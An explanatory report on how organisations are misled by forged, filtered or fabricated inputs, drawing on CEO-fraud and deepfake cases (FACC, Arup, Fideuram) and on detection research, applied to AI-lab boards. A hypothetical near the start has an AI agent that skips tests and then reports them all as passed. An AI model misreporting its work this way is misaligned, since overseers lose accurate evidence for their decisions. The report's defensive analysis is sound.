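# Protecting high-stakes organisational decisions from information manipulated by AI systems

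## How decision-makers are misled, and why AI labs are exposed

Directors and senior executives base most decisions on material that other people prepared, such as reports, slides, emails, phone calls and summaries of long documents. They seldom have time to check this material, and on technical subjects they often lack the expertise to do so. Whoever controls the material can therefore steer a decision without having the authority to make it. Fraudsters have exploited this for at least twenty years by posing as company bosses, and managers have kept bad news from their boards, sometimes without fully intending to. AI makes it easier to imitate a real person's voice or face. AI systems also now write many of the reports that people use to make decisions, so they too can steer those decisions. The problem is acute at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

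Suppose the board of such a lab meets to approve the release of a new model, and each director has read a ten-page summary of the lab's risk report, a written assessment of the dangers of its models that runs to a few hundred pages. An employee on the safety team had an AI model draft the summary and then edited the draft. The risk report relies on tests for dangerous abilities. Engineers designed those tests, but AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) ran most of them, and another model graded the answers. The lab's own staff wrote the summary's page on the findings of an external evaluator, an outside body that tests a lab's models or checks its claims. The paragraph on security comes from a short email by the head of security. The directors received the summary as an attachment to a message from the chief executive's account.

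No director has opened a test log or a transcript. These records are the primary evidence, and the board is four or five steps removed from them.

### Three ways an input goes wrong

Most of the time this arrangement works well enough. When it fails, it fails in one of three ways.

A forged input is a message, document or call that does not come from the person it names. For example, someone might have taken over the chief executive's account and swapped an attachment. A filtered input is true but leaves out facts that would change the decision. The head of security might correctly write that an audit found no critical flaws, but not mention that the auditors never examined the servers that hold the model. A fabricated report is a false account, by a person or an AI system, of work or results. An AI agent might skip forty of two hundred tests after a software error and then report two hundred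 passes. The board would then have a false number, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

That number will probably arrive through a deceived intermediary, a real and honest person or AI system that passes on false information in good faith. Here, the intermediary is the safety employee who copies the two hundred passes into the summary. Knowing one's colleagues is not enough to catch this, because the directors can correctly recognise the employee's voice and be right to trust the employee's character, but still be wrong about the tests.

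A director checking an input might ask who sent it, whether it is true, and whether anything is missing. It helps to separate these questions, because a good answer to one may be useless for answering another.

In a call-back check, the recipient confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender through details already on file, never through details in the request. This establishes who sent the message, so it would expose the hijacked account. It would not reveal the skipped tests, because the employee would sincerely confirm having written the summary. To find out whether the test results are true, somebody has to read the logs or rerun a sample of the tests. But a director who repeats every test in the report and gets the same results still won't know whether the lab ran other tests and left them out. Finding an omission requires either some prior idea of what should be there, such as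 a list of tests that the lab fixed in advance, or a person with separate access to the records who can say what the report omits.

Such a person is useful only as an independent channel, meaning a source of confirmation that whoever controls the first source cannot also control. The same condition applies to dual approval, where two people must each authorise an action, because two approvers who read the same ten pages know no more than one of them would alone.

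### CEO fraud, without AI and with it

Payment fraud provides some of the clearest evidence of how these failures happen, because the missing money is noticed and courts reconstruct the events. In CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior executive to get an employee to send money or data. Police usually count it as business email compromise, the wider category of fraud through spoofed or hijacked business correspondence.

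Many people in France credit the invention of the "fake president" version to Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli con man. *Man explains how China helped his $2 billion con game*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News, describes his first success. On 25 July 2005 a man telephoned Madame G., who ran a branch of La Banque Postale, and claimed to be the bank's chief executive. He convinced her by mentioning details of past meetings, then told her that a secret agent named Paul needed her help with a terrorism investigation. Bombers had killed 52 people in London less than three weeks earlier, so the story was easy to believe. Paul had her buy a separate phone and called her 43 times in three days. On 28 July she took €358,000 in cash to a café and passed the bag under the wall of a toilet stall to a woman who knew the password.

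A former director of the bank Crédit Lyonnais handed over €1 million in much the same way. *Con man sentenced in absentia in France for million-euro hoax* (2015), The Peninsula's report on the trial at which Chikli received seven years in prison, quotes her description of the caller to the court: "He spoke about attacks, confidentiality, he isolates you." Isolation was a large part of why both frauds worked, because an employee who may not talk to anyone cannot check with the real chief executive.

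Ten years after the Madame G. case, fraudsters used the same method by email to take a far larger sum from FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts. Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2021), described the fraud in a ruling that omits the names. On 22 December 2015, a group leader in the accounts department received an email under the chief executive's name. The writer claimed to be preparing a secret takeover, praised her discretion, and told her to discuss the matter only by email, never by phone or in person. She noticed other addresses behind the chief executive's displayed one. But a man posing as a professor, whom the email had mentioned, rang her the same day, and over 92 emails she was persuaded to transfer about €54 million. When she needed a signed instruction to draw on a credit line, the fraudsters sent her one with a signature they had apparently copied from a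 published financial report. FACC's *Annual Financial Report 2015/16* gives the outflow as €52.8 million. The company got €10.9 million frozen in the recipients' accounts and booked the other €41.9 million as a loss.

FACC's dual-approval rule should have stopped this. It required two employees to enter codes from two separate bank cards for each transfer. In practice the group leader made the transfers alone. She kept all the cards in one folder, with the PINs noted beside them. The head of accounting knew that she could make payments alone, but the three managing directors did not. When the finance chief joined in 2011, she had asked about the process, ordered the codes kept apart, and told her two colleagues that the department followed the rule. In 2012 the head of accounting rated payment risk at the lowest of five levels, and the finance chief passed that rating on as well. The outside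 auditors raised no objection to the payment process.

The money was stolen using a forged email, but false assurance about the controls had left the organisation vulnerable. The finance chief had herself been deceived when she passed that assurance on, and the other directors had no reason to doubt her honesty. Nobody in the chain seems to have checked the controls by watching an actual payment go through.

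FACC's supervisory board removed the chief executive in May 2016 for what the company called severe violations of his duties (*DI Walter Stephan (CEO) was revoked from the management board*, 2016). A lower court found that he had not failed in his supervision, according to Reuters' *Austrian court rejects FACC lawsuit against ex-CEO in cyber fraud case*, and the supreme court rejected the company's final appeal. According to Cerha Hempel's *Directors' liability on the occasion of fake president fraud*, the courts reasoned that a director may rely on a colleague who has properly informed him about her own department, unless he has concrete grounds for doubt. The judges also accepted that this type of fraud was not yet known in German-speaking countries, an excuse that no director could offer today. The rule on relying on colleagues seems a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help a board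 find out whether what the colleague said is correct.

AI seems to have first been used in this kind of fraud in March 2019, when the head of a UK energy firm took a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports, citing the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, that he had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The voice convinced him even though he found the request "rather strange", as he wrote in an email that the Washington Post obtained and South China Morning Post's *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist* reprinted.

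The callers rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived, and the third call came from an Austrian number. The director then rang his boss directly. Vice's *Thieves Used Audio Deep Fake of a CEO to Steal $243,000* reports that the two were still talking when the impostor demanded to speak to the director. This call-back check exposed the fraud immediately, but the director had already made the first payment.

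The evidence that this case involved a deepfake is weaker than retellings suggest, though the case is often called the first theft by deepfake. A deepfake is audio, video or images made with AI to imitate a real person, and an audio deepfake is called a voice clone. Investigators identified no suspects. The insurer's fraud expert inferred that the thieves had used commercial voice software, partly because he had tried one such product on his own voice and found the result convincing. The voice may instead have been that of a skilled mimic.

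Fraudsters have also faked video without AI. In 2015 and 2016 a group led by Chikli held video conferences with wealthy people in which a man in a silicone mask, sitting behind an official-looking desk, played the French defence minister. DW's *France* (2020) reported that one Turkish businessman sent $47 million, and that Chikli had been sentenced to a further eleven years in prison. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost money to a video call in which fraudsters used software instead of a mask to impersonate colleagues.

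### The FBI's figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that victims of online crime filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, up from 21,442 the year before, with losses of about $3.05 billion. Of these, 135 were labelled "AI related", with losses of about $30.3 million. That is about 0.5% of the complaints and 1% of the losses.

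The category is broader than the cases above and includes, for example, house buyers who wire a deposit to someone posing as their solicitor. The FBI does not count CEO fraud separately.

The 1% is also probably too low, because the FBI applies the AI label only where the complaint itself refers to AI. An accountant who receives a fluent email in the chief executive's style cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Investment scams caused more than $8 billion in losses, of which $632 million had a reported link to AI. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most scammers did not use AI. Some victims may also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for what a human impostor did. Nobody has a good estimate of the true share.

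FACC lost more money to ordinary emails in a few weeks than was lost to all the business email compromise labelled as involving AI in the FBI's figures for 2025. A company that only bought deepfake-detection software would still be vulnerable to this older kind of email fraud.

### What an AI lab has to decide

A lab's accountants face the same impostors as any other company's when they pay invoices. Its more distinctive decisions are whether to release a model and with what safeguards, whether to pause a training run, and, in a crisis, whether to remove the chief executive. Arrangements differ, but executives usually decide on releases and pauses, often after a safety committee of staff or directors has reviewed the evidence. The board normally decides whether to remove the chief executive, and its members depend on managers for most of what they know about the company.

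A fraudulent payment is an easier problem than these decisions because it depends almost entirely on who sent the request, which the director in the UK established with one phone call. A board can't find out with a phone call whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The directors need to know whether the test results are true and whether the lab left any out, and companies have learned much less from CEO fraud about checking these things than about checking who sent a request.

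An AI lab's mistakes are also harder to undo than a fraudulent transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases of fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot get the copies back.

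Secrecy also makes AI labs easier to deceive. A request to tell nobody should have seemed odd to an accountant at an aircraft parts maker, but it can look like normal procedure at a lab, where staff keep unreleased models and research methods secret from competitors. The colleague who would have spotted the problem may not be cleared to hear about it.

The leading AI labs are also exposed because AI systems now write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. In the release decision described at the start, agents ran the tests, a model graded them and a model drafted the summary. If these are all copies of one model, the board may believe it has several confirmations when it has one source, and a flaw in that model could pass through every stage without an independent check. The employee who edits the draft is the only human check before the board. Unless that employee goes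 back to the logs, they are in much the same position as FACC's finance chief, who honestly reported what the accounts department had told her.

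## Arup, 2024: a video call with false colleagues

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

The fraud began in mid-January with a message sent under the name of the chief financial officer in the UK. The writer said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee, who worked in the finance department, suspected phishing because of the request for secrecy, according to Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*.

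The sender then invited him to an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six others. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported details of the call from a police briefing. The employee recognised people from the finance department at head office. He briefly introduced himself and had no other chance to speak. The "finance chief" spent most of the call giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly. By then the employee had dropped his doubts, because the others looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. The rest of the payment instructions came by instant message, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The fraudsters seem to have needed only one group call to make their messages believable.

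He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week, and discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the whole episode lasted one week. The Standard reports that he contacted head office a week after the transfers. This fits the other dates better, since Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the police heard of the fraud on 29 January.

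Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Nobody had broken into its computer systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). According to a write-up of the case from the University of Hawaii–West Oahu, the investigation was still open in late 2025.

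### Who was really on the call

The police first said that every participant except the victim was fake. Acting senior superintendent Baron Chan told reporters, "Everyone you see is fake", according to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*. Other accounts mention only one impersonated person. A second report in The Standard describes only the finance chief as a generated video, and says that the fraudsters had told other employees of the company to attend as well. The government's reply mentions clips and voices of a single impersonated officer, and the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* refers to a clone of one senior manager.

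Real colleagues could plausibly have joined the call, because the fraudsters also approached other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video. If they did join, they had been deceived too, and their silence may have reassured him as much as any deepfake.

The police have been more consistent about how the fraudsters made the footage. Chan said the fraudsters had taken video and audio of their targets from YouTube and prepared the deepfakes in advance, with no dialogue. The government also said in its reply that there was no interaction. But this is an inference by investigators who had not caught anyone. Tech Monitor quotes Chan as saying "I believe the fraudster downloaded videos in advance" and then used AI to add the voices. According to China Daily (2024), the dialogue may have followed a script.

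The evidence fits a recording fairly well. An employee's self-introduction needs no particular answer, so a recording can carry on after it. The finance chief left before anyone could ask him anything. Senior inspector Tyler Chan pointed out that subordinates seldom interrupt a boss, and that a boss who claims to be busy can hang up as soon as he has given his orders. In May 2024 fraudsters took nearly HK$4 million from another company's Hong Kong employee after a video meeting of almost half an hour, and the police believe they also used altered public footage in that meeting.

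Later writers have sometimes credited the Arup fraudsters with more than the police described. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, cites a case that cost a multinational tens of millions of dollars as an example of real-time impersonation. If that case is Arup, the police account contradicts this description. The one-to-one calls with other staff might have been live, but nobody has said they were.

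### Why the call convinced him

The employee rightly doubted the request and checked it against what he took to be good evidence, the faces and voices of people he knew. But the call was not an independent channel, because the people who sent the message had also set up the call and controlled everything he saw and heard on it.

Seeing several familiar faces on a call feels like getting several confirmations, but they count as only one if the same group of fraudsters supplied them all. The Arup employee was as isolated as Gilbert Chikli's victims in France, even though he appeared to be among colleagues.

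The same thing could happen to the directors of an AI lab who join an emergency meeting through a link in a message. Knowing each other's faces well won't help them if whoever sent the link also chose what appears on the screen. A call-back check would have moved the Arup employee to a channel the fraudsters didn't control, and contact with head office eventually exposed the fraud.

### What has changed since 2024

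After the fraud, the Hong Kong police suggested asking a caller to turn their head or cover part of their face, and asking questions that an impostor would get wrong. Any of these tests should have exposed a recording, because a recording can't respond.

They are less reliable now. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces a webcam user's face with another person's in real time, matching the user's movements and speech. It can work from a single public photo and runs on a consumer graphics card. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though he didn't find it very convincing. The Record reports that the UN's drugs and crime office found more than ten suppliers selling deepfake software on Telegram to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) write in *DeepFake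 Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* that criminals have started using real-time deepfakes for phishing in video meetings.

Firc and colleagues tested whether asking callers to perform actions still helps detect face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two face-swap programs gave them someone else's face. In each session the volunteer first held still, then performed random actions such as turning the head, smiling or putting a hand over the mouth. An existing detector, not trained on either program, scored the footage.

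The researchers measured the detector's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Its AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions.

Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the programs, FaceFusion, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This may be because the researchers had switched on a setting that keeps a hand in front of the face looking natural, but they didn't run the test with it off. Head turns gave higher scores against both programs, though with six volunteers the difference could be chance. Asking a caller to cover part of their face was sensible advice in 2024, but it may already give false comfort against some tools.

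These scores come from software examining the frames, so we can't infer from them whether a person watching the call would have noticed anything. Asking about shared knowledge might work better than asking for gestures, but the man who telephoned Madame G. in 2005 already knew details of past meetings at her bank.

### How well people spot fakes

A good deal of research now indicates that looking harder at the video call would not have helped the employee much.

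Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.87% to 62.10%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 57.31% for video and 62.08% for audio, but the audio average is based on only eight results and its interval runs from 38% to 83%.

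Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, looked only at still images of faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. They found that people were right 56.1% of the time and concluded that this is better than chance. Their disagreement with Diel and colleagues hardly matters to a finance department, because 56% accuracy is too low to justify sending HK$200 million.

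Some voice experiments come closer to the Arup employee's problem because they ask listeners to judge who is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was the real speaker and the other was the clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering yes every time.

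Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would average 50%.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real recordings. In one experiment, 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings as human. In another, also with 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from both kinds of clip, which may have made the task harder than it would be on a phone call. But they ran the experiments in October 2024, and the software has had two years to improve since.

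These results may not apply directly to Arup, because the participants were mostly judging strangers and the employee thought he was looking at people he knew. Familiarity may make fakes easier to detect. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, and note that most listeners know politicians' voices well. An employee in Hong Kong probably knows the voice of the finance chief in London less well than most listeners know those of politicians.

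However, Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse in real life than in these experiments. This is because participants knew that they were there to judge voices or faces, and in most of the tasks knew that some would be fake, whereas an employee on a work call is listening to the instructions.

Training helps a little. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, methods such as practice with feedback and help from AI raised accuracy to 65.14%, and Stockner and colleagues report 62.2% for still faces. Short courses may not achieve even that, since *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not improve their ability to identify them. Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer and unscripted clips, and suggest drawing a suspicious caller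 into conversation with open-ended questions. That seems worth doing, but it would still leave many fakes undetected.

### How well software spots fakes

Companies can also buy software that looks for traces of manipulation. It does very well in the laboratory, but developers train and test most detectors on older fakes, so these detectors may miss fakes made with newer tools.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake, mostly from social media. The AUC of open-source detectors, which had been close to 1 on earlier tests, fell by 50% on the video, 48% on the audio and 45% on the images. The best of them scored 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

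Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy or matched the human analysts who labelled the material, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Ordinary people do badly at this task, but the analysts didn't rely on their eyes and ears alone. They also traced clips back to their original sources and checked whether those sources were trustworthy.

People tended to submit clips that they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to judge than the average fake online, though it may not be harder than a fraud aimed at one company. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made their own set of more than 500,000 high-quality fake images and also got poor results, with fewer than half of the detectors scoring above 0.60. Ordinary image compression could make the detectors much worse, and video-call software also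 compresses its pictures.

Some detectors lose less on fakes from the internet. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports one that scores about 0.99 on controlled collections and about 0.80 on internet fakes. Firc and colleagues obtained 0.988, which is higher than that 0.80, but they tested only six people and two programs. Their complete system, which also checked whether volunteers completed the actions in time, made six errors in 108 sessions, letting through two impostors and turning away four of 36 genuine users.

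Vendors usually advertise accuracy, which depends heavily on the proportion of fakes in the test. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, of which 79 were fake. Commercial products generally did better than the others, but a program that labelled every image as fake would have been 79% accurate. In an office, where nearly every call is genuine, the same program would be wrong nearly every time.

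### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company buys a detector that catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. This is a good detector by the standards above. Suppose also that one call in 1,000 is fake. Over 10,000 calls the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine calls | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

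The detector raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are right and about 98% are false. This happens because genuine calls are far more common than fakes, so the 5% of genuine calls it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of fakes it catches, even though it hasn't malfunctioned.

Nobody knows what share of calls are fake, but one in 1,000 is probably too high for ordinary business. The Hong Kong government counted three deepfake frauds in the first eleven months of 2024, and a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) lists none among the 11,565 technology crimes that police recorded from January to May 2026. Like the FBI's figures, these counts exclude fakes that nobody recognised. If one call in 10,000 were fake, 99.8% of the alarms would be false, and employees would soon learn to dismiss them.

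The company could instead run the detector only on calls in which someone asks for an unusual payment, where fakes should be much more common. If one in five of these calls were fake, about 82% of the alarms would be right. But a call that raised no alarm would still have about a 1 in 39 chance of being fake, so the lack of an alarm would be a poor basis for sending HK$200 million.

False alarms matter less if the company responds to each one with a two-minute phone call to the supposed sender. But a company willing to do that could require a call for every unusual payment, which might also catch fakes that the detector missed.

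## Fideuram and the New York indictment: a false chief executive and a false lawyer

In February 2026 fraudsters convinced the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, that Intesa's chief executive urgently needed money moved abroad. The chairman told his finance department to send it, and about €95 million left the bank. A call-back check would have exposed the Arup fraud, but it would have failed at Fideuram because the order to pay did come from the chairman.

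### How the fraud worked

The chairman, Paolo Molesini, first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for a series of urgent transfers so that Intesa would not miss a deal abroad. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the sender added that the money had to go through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons.

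This excuse explained why a parent bank would need its subsidiary to pay, and it kept the transfers away from Intesa's own treasury staff, who might have known there was no such deal. The amount didn't stand out either. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that a total close to €100 million is normal for this kind of operation, and that Fideuram manages about €450 billion.

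Next, Molesini took a phone call from a man who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. The caller offered to act as intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the call. The fraudsters had copied his voice with AI, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

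Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then listed the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. After that, Molesini told Fideuram's finance director to go ahead, and the director made the transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

Fideuram's internal controls detected the fraud soon afterwards, and the bank alerted other banks and the authorities in several countries. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Fideuram also filed a criminal complaint. Milan prosecutors then worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. The fraudsters had already converted much of the rest to cryptocurrency.

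Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation, and il Giornale reports that the bank appears to have taken no action against him. Prosecutors have at least one suspect, but Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) notes that the name on file may be invented.

### How reliable the figures are

The press accounts disagree on how long the fraud took. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the €95 million left within a few hours. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* says the fraud ran from 23 to 25 February. Both could be right if the deception lasted three days and the transfers took only hours. But if the transfers were spread over three days, Fideuram had many more chances to stop the later ones.

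The accounts also differ on how much money was recovered and lost. Reuters reports roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A second article in the Milan paper il Giornale, *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. These figures add up to €95 million, perhaps because someone calculated the recovered amount by subtracting the missing money from the total. La Stampa puts the loss at €39.5 million.

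Reuters' €53 million looks like the sum of the €40 million from China and the €13 million from Portugal. Most accounts say that the Chinese bank blocked "more than" €40 million, so the true figure may be several million higher, which would close most of the gap. Fideuram may not have all of this money back. The Chinese bank returned what it had blocked, but a judge in Milan ordered the seizure of the Portuguese money in May, which does not by itself return it to Fideuram. On Reuters' figures, about 56% of the money was recovered, close to the 58% that the FBI's recovery team froze in its cases in 2025.

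Nearly every outlet gives the figure of €95 million, but it is not certain, because it may rest on the reporting of only two outlets, Corriere della Sera and Reuters. Corriere broke the story, and Il Post, Forbes Italia, Sky TG24 and il Giornale all credit it. Reuters had two unnamed sources of its own. Both banks declined to comment.

The evidence for a cloned voice is even weaker. None of these accounts mentions a recording of the call, so the claim may rest on Molesini's memory and what investigators inferred, much as in the UK energy firm's case in 2019. A bank should respond in much the same way whether software or a mimic produced the voice, since in either case the caller wasn't the lawyer.

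Milan prosecutors are also investigating two smaller frauds against banks. In one, a manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026. BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) reports that she had received messages from an email account that seemed to belong to an employee of her bank. The other fraud cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Il Giornale describes cloned voices as central to both, but BusinessOnline cautions that not every source reports this, and that a false email account may have been enough to deceive the manager. Il Giornale adds that the three investigations are unconnected for now.

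### Why ringing the chairman would not have helped

The money would still have gone if the finance director had, as a precaution, called Molesini on a number already on file. He would have reached the real chairman, who would have confirmed the order and might have added that he had just spoken to the lawyer himself. The call would have made the finance director more confident.

Molesini was deceived into relaying the instruction, so the finance department heard it from the right person, in his own voice, and he meant it. Deepfake-detection software would have correctly found no manipulation in that conversation. A second approver who relied on the chairman's word would have been no better able to detect the fraud.

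Other calls would probably have ended the fraud within minutes. Messina would have said that he had sent no message, and Nastasi that he was not working on any such deal. Someone in Intesa's treasury could have said whether a technical problem was really holding up payments, which is a useful check because it tests the story without depending on reaching either man. Molesini or the finance director could have made any of these calls, but they would have needed to take the phone numbers from the bank's own records.

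The false claim passed from the fraudsters to Molesini and from Molesini to the finance director. Calling anyone who has already accepted the claim will only confirm it, so the check has to reach the claim's supposed source, in this case Messina. "Did you order this?" was therefore the wrong question to ask the chairman. A better one would have been "Who asked you for this, and have you spoken to them on a number we already had?"

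That is an awkward thing to ask one's chairman, and it is probably just as awkward for a subsidiary's chairman to call the head of the group and ask whether he really sent a message. A written rule makes both easier, because an employee who follows it isn't accusing anyone of being gullible. The rule would have to cover the most senior people too. Chairmen usually lead the board and leave payments to managers, so such an order from Molesini was arguably unusual in itself, but few finance directors would want to point that out.

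An AI lab could be deceived in this way even if no payment were involved. Suppose the chair of the board tells the other directors that an external evaluator has just phoned to report a serious danger in a new model, and that the lab must withdraw it today. The chair is honest, but the caller was an impostor who wanted to damage the lab. Directors who ring the chair will hear the same story, because the chair believes it. They need to ring the evaluator, using contact details that the lab held before the crisis began.

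### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that the same pairing of a false chief executive and a false lawyer was used to target far more companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August, and Sheetrit in the UK in September. The US has requested their extradition. Prosecutors have not yet proved their case in court, so what follows is allegation.

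The department appears to use "super intelligence" to mean software that imitates voices and faces, which other reports call AI. The phrase may mislead readers who know it as a term for AI far beyond human ability.

ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the alleged method. An employee in a company's accounts department received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm. The lawyer, also played by a member of the group, gave instructions to wire large sums to accounts around the world. The group then converted the money into cryptocurrency and divided it.

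Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million over more than a year and a half. The victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, a pet food company in Florida and a British financial technology firm. Rivera (2026), in *Clonaban voces de CEOs con IA y ahora enfrentan la justicia*, gives the period as 2024 to 2026 and places the victims in at least four countries. Most of the targeted companies presumably did not pay, but the published figures don't include the share that did.

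The FBI labelled $30.3 million of 2025 losses from business email compromise as AI-related. If prosecutors are right, one group took more than four times that amount. The two figures cover different periods and countries, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests the FBI's figure leaves out many such losses.

According to prosecutors, Soall mainly played the lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script was meant both to make him sound like a real lawyer and to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. The group used AI for the voices and faces, but seems to have relied on the script to stop employees from checking with each other.

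The method resembles the one used at Fideuram, but that isn't evidence that the same people were responsible, because fraudsters posing as bosses have long introduced false helpers. Madame G.'s caller in 2005 handed her over to someone posing as a secret agent, and the emails to FACC's accounts department introduced a supposed professor. In each case the helper gave the instructions on the false boss's authority. A lawyer suits the helper's role particularly well because companies use outside lawyers for large deals and people expect lawyers to insist on confidentiality.

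The helper also looks like a second source, as the false colleagues did at Arup. Molesini heard from what seemed to be two people at different organisations, one of whom he knew personally.

At Fideuram the false lawyer rang the victim, whereas in the New York case the employees were allegedly told to contact the lawyer themselves. An employee who did so may have felt that making the contact was a proper check, but whoever supplied the lawyer's details also decided who would answer. A rule to always call to confirm would not have protected these employees unless it also specified where to get the number.

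### How secrecy and urgency block checks

BusinessOnline lists confidentiality and urgency among the usual features of CEO fraud. Both are often treated as warning signs, but each also helps the fraudster by removing particular checks.

Employees who believe they may not discuss a request can't check it with colleagues. A colleague might know that the chief executive is on a plane or that the company isn't buying another company, or might find the request strange. At FACC, the fraudsters' instructions also ruled out calling the real chief executive.

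Urgency discourages the victim from waiting until the real boss is free, and it may get the money out before anyone reviews the payment. It also helps the fraudsters after the transfer. Il Post explains that a receiving bank may be able to block stolen money if it learns of the fraud promptly and the money is still in the account. Fideuram recovered €40 million from China this way, but the missing €36 million had already been transferred elsewhere.

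The reports on Fideuram describe an urgent request but do not mention a demand for secrecy. The fraudsters may not have needed one, since a bank's chairman can order a payment without consulting many people.

Neither secrecy nor urgency proves fraud, because real takeovers are also secret and sometimes urgent. A finance department that refused every confidential request would soon get in the way of the company's business. But an employee can keep a deal confidential and still call the person who is said to have ordered it. If Messina had really asked for the transfers, a call from Molesini would have told him only what he already knew.

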